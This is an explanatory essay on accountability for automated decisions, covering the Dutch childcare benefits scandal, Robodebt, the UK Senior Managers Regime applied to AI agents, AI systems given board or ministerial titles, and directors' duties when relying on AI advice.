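Checking one group more often than another can produce results that seem to justify the extra checks. Suppose there are 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 foreign applicants, and 5% of each group make a serious mistake. If officials check 200 Dutch applications and 400 foreign ones, they will find about 10 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. A model trained on those totals would rate foreign applicants as twice as risky unless its developers corrected for the number of checks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats the Dutch model as a self-learning system, and such systems are especially prone to this problem.

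### All or nothing

Being selected for a check was more than a nuisance because the consequences were disproportionate. For example, a family's childcare might cost €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €9,000 and the parents must pay €1,000. If the parents can prove that they paid only €900, a proportionate rule might reclaim €100, or perhaps a tenth of the benefit. The Dutch tax authority reclaimed the whole €9,000, and a family with the same gap in three years' records owed €27,000.

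The authority believed the law required this. For years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, agreed, until October 2019, when it held that the authority could reclaim less. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which often prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments.

Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that tens of thousands of families, many of them poor or from ethnic minorities, fell into hardship. It describes the case of Chermaine Leysner, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay childcare benefits going back to 2008. The tax authority did not launch the risk model until 2013, so the model cannot have triggered that letter, although journalists often use her case to illustrate the harm that algorithms can do.

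In December 2020 a Dutch parliamentary inquiry called the childcare benefits scandal an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and led the next government. The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality, so the money went from one part of the state to another.

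### What the software did, and what people did

Australia tried a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, which offers one way to estimate how much of the harm came from the software. Staff still used the tax office's figures to raise a debt when someone didn't reply, so the method was just as unsound. Replacing the software with people would therefore not have fixed Robodebt, but it would have harmed far fewer people, at 20,000 reviews a year instead of 20,000 a week.

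The online system added faults of its own. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when an employer's name was written in two different ways. Officials launched it with known problems unresolved, as happened with Medicare's WISeR pilot. But even without bugs, it would have divided annual income by the number of fortnights, because officials had asked for that.

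In the Netherlands, too, officials harmed families without using the model. A team investigating organised fraud suspected whole childminding agencies and stopped benefits for the parents who used them. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families in one such case and found their treatment disproportionately harsh.

The model selected which families officials checked, and its use of nationality made that selection discriminatory. Removing nationality would have spread the checks more evenly, but the selected families would still have faced demands to repay the full benefit. If the tax authority had kept the model but reclaimed only the amounts parents had not proved, the selection would still have been unlawful, but few families would have been ruined.

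Australian officials understood income averaging well. The Dutch rule on full recovery was public, and judges repeatedly applied it. Neither scheme therefore fits the common account of an agency that trusted a machine it didn't understand.

### What public bodies owe beyond accuracy

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that automation was weakening the procedures that protect people from government mistakes. The US Supreme Court had ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must give people a hearing before cutting off their welfare. Citron worried that a hearing is of little use if nobody can explain how the computer reached its result.

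Citron also described how programmers can change the law by accident. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which then denied people benefits they were entitled to. If officials had written those rules as regulations, they would normally have had to publish them and invite comments first. Citron proposed testing by outsiders, training for hearing officers on automation bias, and records that show which rules produced each decision. She also wanted agencies not to automate decisions that call for discretion.

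Colorado's errors were mostly mistranslations of policy into code, whereas Robodebt's code did what senior officials intended. Citron's procedures would still have helped the people who received Robodebt letters, because those procedures do not depend on why a decision is wrong.

An agency also needs legal authority, because even an accurate system produces unlawful debts if the statute requires a different calculation. Services Australia, which took over from the Department of Human Services, had long used another method, income apportionment, which spread a person's earnings across neighbouring benefit fortnights. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* says that the agency did this where the law did not permit it. Parliament later made the method lawful retrospectively. Since June 2026 the agency has been asking people to start repaying such debts again, according to Services Australia's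 *Information about income apportionment*, which says that "Income apportionment is not Robodebt". The error is usually smaller than under Robodebt, since the earnings move by a few weeks instead of months, but the change shows that legal limits give people little protection when the government can change the law retrospectively.

Notice means telling people what the agency proposes to do in time for them to respond. Sending a letter to an address recorded five years earlier hardly qualifies, and neither does asking people to confirm an income figure without telling them what the agency will do with it.

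The duty to give reasons was the easiest to meet. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so the woman with the A$5,850 debt could not see that it had assigned her wages to months when she had none. The software already held those numbers, and printing them would have cost almost nothing. Dutch parents who asked for their files got pages that officials had largely blacked out. An American lender must tell a rejected applicant more than either government told the people it was taking money from.

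People should also be able to make their case to someone who can change the decision before it takes effect. Robodebt technically gave people a chance to respond, but they had to produce evidence that the department could itself have obtained from employers.

Some Australians successfully appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members set aside their debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the department could do this quietly. Later, when a woman took her case to the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which helped it avoid a ruling on the method. Correcting one decision on appeal is enough when a mistake is isolated, but Robodebt repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, so each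 successful appeal should have prompted the department to check the other debts.

### Would later reforms have stopped them?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Agencies would explain in plain language how their systems work, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the systems' rules. A new or existing body would audit the systems. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but the commission had only asked it to "consider" legislation on automated decisions.

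The Australian government is still considering how to regulate automated decision-making. A public consultation ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk decisions and give people a right to a fast review. Parliament has not passed it.

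Publishing the rules probably would not have stopped Robodebt. By January 2017 newspapers were widely reporting the flaw in income averaging, and the government responded by attacking its critics. An auditor with the power to suspend the system would have had a better chance, but only if it did its own legal analysis. The Ombudsman relied too much on what officials told him.

Australian parliamentary committees examine bills that authorise automated decisions. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), they ask, for example, whether the system would apply fixed criteria where officials should judge each case individually. Robodebt would have escaped this scrutiny because its designers never asked for legislation.

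From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that this duty covers ordinary software as well as AI, so it would apply to a system like Robodebt. But few people read privacy policies, and a sentence about data-matching would not have told those who do that the debts were unlawful.

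The reform most likely to have stopped Robodebt concerns cabinet proposals rather than automation. The Royal Commission recommended that a proposal to cabinet include any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. In 2015, this would have shown the lawyers' warning to every minister who approved the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process. Officials could still withhold advice, but doing so would break an explicit rule.

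American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, although an agency's own chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

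The memorandum would not have covered Robodebt, because it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion, and American bank supervisors left simple rules out of their guidance on models. In each case, the exclusion depends on how the software works rather than how much damage it can do.

The Dutch model would be easier to catch. The AI Act treats systems that public bodies use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to reclaim them, as high-risk, with duties that apply from December 2027. Under the American memorandum, the tax authority could have argued that the model only chose which files to check and that an official made each decision. An honest impact assessment under either set of rules should have flagged the use of nationality, which was already unlawful. Neither set of rules would have changed the rule on full recovery, so a family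 selected by a fairer model would still have owed €9,000 over a missing €100.

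## The UK rule that a named senior manager answers for AI

Australia needed a Royal Commission with the power to compel evidence to find out which officials had known what about Robodebt. British financial regulators try to settle part of that question in advance. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank must name the person responsible for each part of its business, and regulators can punish that person for failing to keep it under control.

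Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators could rarely hold anyone senior to account because so many committees and departments had shared in each bad decision. It began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. It responds to Bovens's problem of many hands by letting the regulator pursue a named individual as well as the firm. The regime has no special rules for AI, so a manager answers for an AI agent in her area much as she answers for her staff and software.

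### What the regulator has to prove

Every senior manager needs the regulators' approval and has a statement of responsibilities, a document that lists what she answers for. If the bank breaks a rule, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority can act against her, but it has to prove three things:

- The bank broke the rule.
- She was responsible for the activity in which this happened.
- She did not take the steps one could reasonably expect from someone in her position to stop the breach from happening or continuing.

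Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulators before the duty took effect.

The regulators can also act if she breaks their conduct rules, which require her to take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under effective control. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the FCA's guidance on these rules emphasises "personal culpability". Culpability depends on whether she acted deliberately and whether her conduct fell below a reasonable standard, so a bad outcome alone is not enough to establish it.

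The penalties include fines, public censure, limits on her role and a ban from working in finance. FCA rules forbid the bank from paying her fine. Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail can also be prosecuted for a separate criminal offence and imprisoned for up to seven years. Mills thinks personal accountability could be especially useful if firms race to adopt AI. A manager cannot pass on the loss of her career, even if her bank treats fines as a cost of growing quickly.

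The regulators are now revising the regime. By April 2026 they had issued policy statements for the first phase, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Their 2025 proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps. Most of the proposed changes were administrative, such as giving firms more time to replace a senior manager who leaves unexpectedly. Simmons & Simmons also report that the Treasury has consulted on extending the regime to appointed representatives, which are businesses that operate under another firm's authorisation.

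### When an agent closes the wrong accounts

Suppose the plumber's bank lets an AI agent close accounts it links to money laundering. When several customers pay her in cash in the same week, the agent mistakes her deposits for laundering and closes her account. It makes the same mistake with other sole traders and closes the accounts of 20 honest customers a day.

Several managers may have to answer for a failure like this. The head of retail banking is the obvious one if her statement of responsibilities covers current accounts, but the chief operating officer runs the bank's technology, the chief risk officer oversees its controls, and another manager is responsible for preventing money laundering. The regulators have declined to create a separate senior manager role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operating officer in many firms, but doubts that the head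 of a business area could escape responsibility by pointing to colleagues in technology or risk.

The FCA would first have to show that the bank broke a rule. Banks are free to close accounts for good reasons, so a wrong closure is not automatically a breach. But the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the FCA could argue that the bank breached this duty by giving the agent this power without testing it on sole traders.

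The next issue is what the head of retail banking did, and when. Say the first report of wrong closures reaches her on the fifth day. If she stops the agent at the end of the sixth day, it will have wrongly closed 120 accounts. If she waits until the end of the fortieth, it will have wrongly closed 800. She may be able to defend the first 120 if the agent had passed sensible tests. The other 680 are much harder to defend, because she knew about the problem and let the agent continue.

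These records would help her to show that she took reasonable steps:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Test results from before the launch, including results for sole traders | She had evidence that the agent could tell laundering from unusual but honest behaviour |
| Notes of objections to the proposal and what the bank changed in response | Someone with relevant expertise had challenged it |
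| Limits on the agent, such as a daily maximum or a power to freeze accounts but not close them | She had planned for mistakes that the tests missed |
| Weekly figures on closures, complaints and reopened accounts | She could have noticed a problem quickly |
| A dated log of warnings and responses | She acted once she knew |

Extensive records don't prove that a senior manager took reasonable steps. If the minutes show that a committee approved the AI agent after ten minutes without asking a question, they support the FCA's case more than hers.

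Reed and colleagues argue that firms have a perverse incentive not to monitor their AI closely, because monitoring produces evidence that regulators can use against them, while a firm that hardly looks can plead ignorance. The duty to take reasonable steps should weaken this incentive, since failing to monitor a powerful agent is itself a failure to take such steps. But it does so only if the FCA treats missing records at least as severely as records of a problem that the manager found and fixed.

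The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case, in which a manager approves an AI tool after a successful pilot, although advisers warn her that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly in ways nobody can fully prevent. Customers wait two days for a result instead of a month, and 95% get the same outcome as before. In the other 5% of cases, the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable.

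The benefit to most customers does not settle this case, because 500 of the 10,000 would suffer and the FCA would want to know whether the senior manager could have protected them at a reasonable cost. She would have a good defence if nobody could have predicted which cases would go wrong and the bank corrected mistakes within days. Her defence would be weak if those 500 cases had the tool's lowest confidence scores and she had decided not to send them to staff.

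### What the Mills Review found

Mills concluded in July 2026 that the regulatory framework "remains sound". He drew on 140 written submissions, an online survey of 5,026 consumers, focus groups, and meetings with firms, academics and regulators in Britain and abroad. No firm argued for changing how the regime assigns accountability, though many wanted clearer guidance on how to apply it to AI.

This is good evidence that firms can tolerate the regime but weaker evidence that it works, because it comes from the firms the regime constrains. The consumer survey covered people's use of AI and their trust in it, so it doesn't show whether the regime works either. Enforcement cases against managers over AI systems would be a better test, but there appear to have been none.

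Mills expects the regime to work well while people still make the decisions, up to the consultant level of his scale. At the approver level, he thinks managers will find it harder to oversee what the AI system does. At the observer level, he expects it will still be clear which manager is accountable, but that manager will find it hard to show that anyone had meaningful control.

In the account-closure example, an analyst at the consultant level can write down why she closed the plumber's account. At the observer level, no person made that decision, so the head of retail banking would have to defend the agent's tests, limits and monitoring instead, and the agent may have changed since she approved it. Mills thinks more transparent models and better testing tools could eventually make this easier.

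He may be too optimistic about the lower levels. Experiments on human review suggest that an analyst who formally makes each decision may catch few of the AI system's errors. The bank would then record decisions as human when the system had largely determined them.

Mills would limit the FCA's own AI to the approver level. Agents could sort firms' reports, compare evidence with the rules and draft requests for information, but human supervisors would approve these actions and remain responsible for decisions to intervene. He also says the FCA should meet the standards it sets for firms, including being able to explain and audit what its systems do. He expects oversight to become harder at the approver level, so the FCA would have to solve the same problem as the managers it supervises.

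### Parliament's criticism and the FCA's guide

In January 2026, however, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough to manage the risks. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that the committee criticised a "wait and see" approach. The committee's inquiry began in February 2025 and received 84 written submissions and correspondence from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

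The committee asked the FCA to explain in practical guidance, before 2027, what its consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on it. Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers were making similar requests, because gaps in the rules could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failures.

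Addleshaw Goddard describes evidence to the committee that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque AI tools, and that uncertainty about personal liability may have discouraged firms from adopting AI. This caution is partly justified, because a manager who cannot tell how a tool might harm customers should be slow to approve it. Vague rules do more damage when they also discourage managers from approving tools they have tested well.

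The committee published the official responses on 16 April. The Treasury agreed that adopting AI safely offered significant opportunities, and it also acknowledged the risks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA planned a guide to good and poor practice rather than new AI rules.

The FCA published that guide, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It gives examples from the FCA's supervision, its discussions with industry and the projects in its AI Lab, where firms can test their systems. It is meant to help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the guide does little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)).

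On 24 November the FCA followed this with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA reminded firms that the obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). This confirms who answers for an agent, but a manager also needs to know how much testing is enough.

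More specific guidance could also change how strict the rules are in practice. In theory, a British financial firm must achieve the required outcomes, whatever the reason for a failure. Reed and colleagues argue that regulators often go easier on firms that followed their guidance, which turns the obligation into something closer to a duty of due diligence. This gives managers good reason to want detailed guidance, and customers good reason to want that guidance to be demanding.

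### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly take the blame for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias made the best-known case for this in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned from experience, so its makers and users can't fully predict or control what it does.
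3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. His second premise resembles Reed and colleagues' concern about agents that choose their own methods.

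The main reply is that a manager can be responsible for choosing to deploy the machine. The head of retail banking could control whether the bank used the agent, what it was allowed to do and how quickly customers could get their accounts back, even though she could not control whether it closed the plumber's account. She could also foresee mistakes without knowing whom they would affect. If tests find that 2% of closures are wrong, she should expect about 20 wrong closures in every 1,000.

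This reply shows that "control" is ambiguous. It could mean control over each output, but then the first premise is too strong, because employers answer for staff even though they cannot predict every choice their staff make. If responsibility requires only control over the risk, the second premise is usually false, since managers can test an agent, limit it or leave it switched off.

The reply works less well when no sensible test would have revealed the problem. The bank might have tested the agent thoroughly, limited its powers and watched it closely, but an unforeseen combination of circumstances still led the agent to close 50 accounts in an hour. The bank acted reasonably both in deploying the agent and afterwards. Matthias's gap remains in such cases, though they are much rarer than his argument suggests.

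The Senior Managers Regime leaves this gap open for individuals, because a manager who took reasonable steps has not broken her duty. The bank may still have to answer to the FCA and give its customers redress, even if none of its staff deserve blame. The Dutch tax authority tried to avoid responsibility for its discriminatory risk scores by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had poorly understood the model. According to Reed and colleagues, the data protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

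In a 2021 paper that Mills cites, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four kinds. One concerns who deserves blame after a failure, and another concerns who has a duty to prevent it. The regime does more to address the second, because it gives a named person that duty before the agent starts closing accounts.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will take the blame than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the company behind it, even though the operator may have had little real control.

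One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise, and they lost control. She argues that blaming the pilots obscures how the automated system had shaped their skills and the situation they faced.

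A bank could create the same problem by asking a junior analyst to approve 400 of the agent's closures in a seven-hour shift, about one a minute. Her name would be on every wrong closure, even though she chose neither the agent nor her workload. The regime partly protects her because the FCA can pursue the manager who made those choices. But conduct rules also apply to most bank staff, so the analyst could still be disciplined while the manager claims to have dealt with the problem.

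The senior manager could herself become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she didn't control. The bank's parent company may have chosen the agent, and the chief operating officer's staff may run it, while the head of retail banking is named in the statement of responsibilities. The law protects her in principle, because the FCA has to consider what someone in her position could have done, such as objecting in writing, asking for limits or refusing to let the agent close her customers' accounts. If she could do none of these things, the bank had named the wrong person.

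This is an argument against a separate senior manager for AI. The FCA would have an obvious person to question, but other managers might leave the risks of their own tools to a colleague who doesn't run their departments. The regulators' current approach makes it harder to work out who is responsible but keeps more of the responsibility with people who can change how the bank uses AI.

### When a supplier controls the model

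Many firms told Mills that they expect to answer for outcomes but have little view of, or control over, the models they buy. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm may not know about a model's risks:

- The supplier knows about a risk but keeps it confidential.
- The supplier does not know about it either.
- The risk appears only when several companies' technologies work together.

The head of retail banking can do something about each of these. If the bank is large enough to insist, she can make disclosure and notice of updates a condition of the contract. She can have the whole system tested on the bank's own customers, which could reveal faults in how its parts interact. For risks that nobody knows about, she can limit the damage by letting the agent freeze accounts for a day but not close them.

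The regulators have already punished a manager for relying too much on a supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform run by a company in the same group, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised the supplier adequately, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

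The TSB case did not involve AI, and a bank can check a supplier's readiness more easily than the inner workings of a language model. Addleshaw Goddard warns that detailed checks may be unrealistic when a supplier keeps its model secret. That would excuse a manager for not inspecting the model, but would not by itself excuse her for letting it close accounts. If the supplier won't explain the model and the bank's own tests can't rule out serious harm, the reasonable step may be not to use it for that purpose.

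Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but also hold suppliers to account according to what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. A supplier that changed its model without telling the bank would share responsibility for the wrong closures. This would match responsibility to control better than the current rules do, but regulators would have to work out each company's part in a failure.

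Britain already has a limited power to regulate suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the financial regulators then oversee its services to the sector. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated, and in July Reed and colleagues expected this to happen by the end of 2026. Designation would help most with an outage that affected many banks at once. If an update to the model led one bank to close the plumber's account, she would still have to complain to her bank, which could try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract.

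## AI systems on company boards and in government

British banks must name a person who is accountable for each AI agent. A few organisations have given an AI system a seat on the board or a ministerial title, which seems like the opposite approach, but it is hard to tell from the titles how much power these systems have.

| System | Announced role | Legal position | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
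| VITAL, Deep Knowledge Ventures, 2014 | Board member with a vote on investments | Observer | The firm's human board members |
| Aiden Insight, IHC, 2024 | Board observer with no vote | Observer | IHC's directors |
| SKAI, Samruk-Kazyna, 2025 | Board member with a vote | Doubtful | The fund's human directors |
| Diella, Albanian government, 2025 | Minister for public procurement | Software for which the prime minister is responsible | Officials and the prime minister |

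### Three systems in the boardroom

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests in treatments for diseases of ageing, announced in May 2014 that a software program called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL compared biotechnology companies by their finances, clinical trials, patents and earlier funding. Software cannot be a director under Hong Kong law, and the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later explained that the board treated VITAL as a member with observer status.

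But the board had agreed not to make any investment that VITAL did not support, which gave the software a veto in practice. The human members could drop this agreement at any time, so every refusal was still legally their decision. By 2017 Kaminskiy was crediting VITAL with keeping the firm out of overhyped projects that might have ruined it. The firm does not appear to have published a list of the companies VITAL rejected, so outsiders can't check how many of them failed.

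IHC, a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, took a more modest step in February 2024 by introducing Aiden Insight as a board observer without a vote. The technology company G42 built it with Microsoft to analyse IHC's business data, assess risks and follow market trends for the directors. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chaired both IHC and G42 at the time, which is a good reason to have the system tested independently. IHC does not appear to have described a decision that Aiden Insight changed.

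In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that owns much of Kazakhstan's state industry, announced that an AI system called SKAI would be a voting board member. SKAI was trained on the fund's internal documents and past board decisions. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only human beings to sit on boards, so SKAI's vote is probably only advisory unless a special rule exempts the fund.

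Even if an AI system's vote on a board were valid, it would seldom change the result. On a board of eight people and one AI system, the system's vote changes a simple majority decision only when the people split four to four. A system that writes the briefing every director reads could influence every decision without voting.

People still visibly run the fund. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov led a board meeting in August 2026 that reviewed its results (Kazpravda.kz, *Олжас Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»*, 2026). The fund got a new head in December as President Tokayev called for major reform (Kemelova, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, 2026). There appears to be no public record of how SKAI has voted.

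### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians get documents from a government website. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would make public tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

However, Diella was not among the ministers the president appointed. The president's decree appointed only Rama and gave him a "specific function", as his office explained in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*. The Albanian Government's list of ministers describes this function as responsibility for setting up and running a virtual ministry called Diella. The human ministers took an oath with a hand on the constitution.

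Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports that their party objected to delegating public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices. This objection resembles the philosophers' worry about responsibility gaps.

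The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. It held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). But it found no grounds to review the decrees, because they set no general rules, the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state, and there was no office-holder whose eligibility the court could examine.

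The court published its full reasoning in November. It called Diella a program without legal capacity and a tool for processing data in public procurement, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The government therefore kept Diella largely because the program is not legally a minister. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

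Diella's practical role has also been small. Rama said the government was ready to start building the procurement system Diella is meant to work in, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would collect each company's records from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to gather paperwork. It would also help to draft technical specifications, set price limits and evaluate bids, but people would still make the decisions. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, the agency reports in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

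Bribery is still possible when software evaluates bids, because people control the software. An official could also write the specification for a new road so that only his cousin's company qualifies. The company would then win even an honest evaluation of the bids. If Diella drafted the specification, this opportunity would pass from the official to whoever can change Diella's instructions.

The worry is plausible. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August prosecutors had indicted nobody, and the tenders in question did not include Diella's development. An actor has also sued the government, alleging that it used her face and voice for the minister without permission. The government denies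 this.

### What directors may hand over

In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director must be a natural person. Britain lets one company serve as a director of another, as long as the second company also has at least one human director. Software cannot be a director in either place because it is not a legal person.

Boards can still delegate a great deal. Executives run the company day to day, and directors often depend on accountants, engineers and lawyers for facts they could not establish themselves. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers and employees, or on an outside expert. The company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care, and the directors must reasonably believe the subject falls within the expert's competence.

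The Delaware statute describes this expert as a "person", so directors who rely directly on an AI system's output may not get the same protection. It would be safer for the finance director to examine the output and include it in her own report.

In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's Supreme Court listed ways for shareholders to defeat this protection. They can show, for example, that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the same court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a 20-minute presentation, without reading the agreement or asking for a proper valuation. Delaware has since let companies excuse directors from paying damages when they breach their duty through carelessness, though not when they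 act in bad faith.

British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence. They may follow advice, but they must understand the business well enough to supervise the people they delegate to. In *Re Westmid Packing Services* (1998), the Court of Appeal said that a board must not let one individual dominate it, and the same principle would presumably apply to software.

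If a British board habitually follows an outsider's instructions, the outsider can become a "shadow director" with legal duties, unless the outsider is only giving professional advice. Software cannot take on those duties, so the directors keep them all. They must also monitor the company's risks, including those the software creates.

### Closing a plant on an AI system's advice

Suppose a British manufacturer's AI system recommends closing a plant with 400 workers. Closure would cost £12 million now. The system predicts that the plant's largest customer will leave, in which case closure would save £3 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, those savings are worth £20.1 million today, so the company would gain £8.1 million. If the customer stays, closure would save only £1 million a year and leave the company £5.3 million worse off.

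Closure is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of losing the customer is at least 5.3 ÷ (8.1 + 5.3), or just under 40%. To make a good decision, the directors need to know that the recommendation depends on one customer, so that someone can ask the customer directly, but they don't need to understand the system's inner workings.

A board has relied on the system properly if it does this, considers selling the plant or running it at lower output, and then agrees with the system's recommendation. If it only reads a one-page summary and votes after five minutes, it is acting much more like the directors in *Van Gorkom*, even if the closure turns out well.

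Now suppose the board has resolved that any plant the system selects will close unless a director objects within 48 hours. This rule fully delegates the decision, and for a decision this large that is abdication, because a plant can close without any director having judged whether it should. The same rule could be sensible for reordering bolts. Those decisions are small and frequent, so the board can judge the system by its results and change it before much goes wrong.

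Automatic closure would cause another legal problem in Britain, where employers planning large-scale redundancies must first consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid them. Consultation could not serve that purpose if the closure had already taken effect.

### Should the more reliable decider decide?

Company law takes for granted that people should be in charge. If an AI system would decide better, somebody has to explain why they should be. The argument for letting it decide is short:

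1. Whoever would make a decision most reliably should make it.
2. Some AI systems are, or will be, more reliable than people at some important decisions.
3. Therefore, those systems should make those decisions.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered the best support for something like the first premise, although he was writing about law and government. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. For example, a restaurant owner already has reason not to poison her customers. If she is more likely to avoid it by following food safety rules than by trusting her own judgment, the rules have authority over her.

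Raz also thought that a justified instruction replaces the reasons behind it, so the person following it should not weigh them all again. Doing so can make the decision worse. Suppose an AI system is right about 90% of yes-or-no decisions and a director about 70%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of all decisions, made up of 27% where the system is right and 7% where the director is. If she backs her own view whenever they disagree, she will be wrong in about four out of five of those cases. This is one reason people working with a more accurate system often do worse than the system alone.

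Raz allowed that an authority's instructions might not bind people when it makes a clear mistake, which is different from a big one. If someone adds thirty whole numbers and gets a fraction, anybody can see the error without redoing the sum, even if the error is tiny. A director who followed Raz could reject an AI system's closure plan if it assumed the plant had 4,000 workers when it obviously did not, and otherwise defer to the system if she had good reason to trust it.

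However, Raz's account does not fully support the first premise. He accepted that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding correctly, as most people would say about choosing a spouse. He also thought that authority could extend to some people and subjects but not others. If a system forecasts orders better than the directors do, they have reason to trust its forecasts, but this doesn't give it authority over whether the company should leave a town.

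### When nobody can check the result

The second premise is hardest to establish for the decisions that matter most to a board. If the company closes the plant, it will never learn how the plant would have done. Closures are also rare. Even if independent experts judged a system right in all ten closures it had recommended, its true accuracy could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/10), the same calculation as for Utah's prescription renewals).

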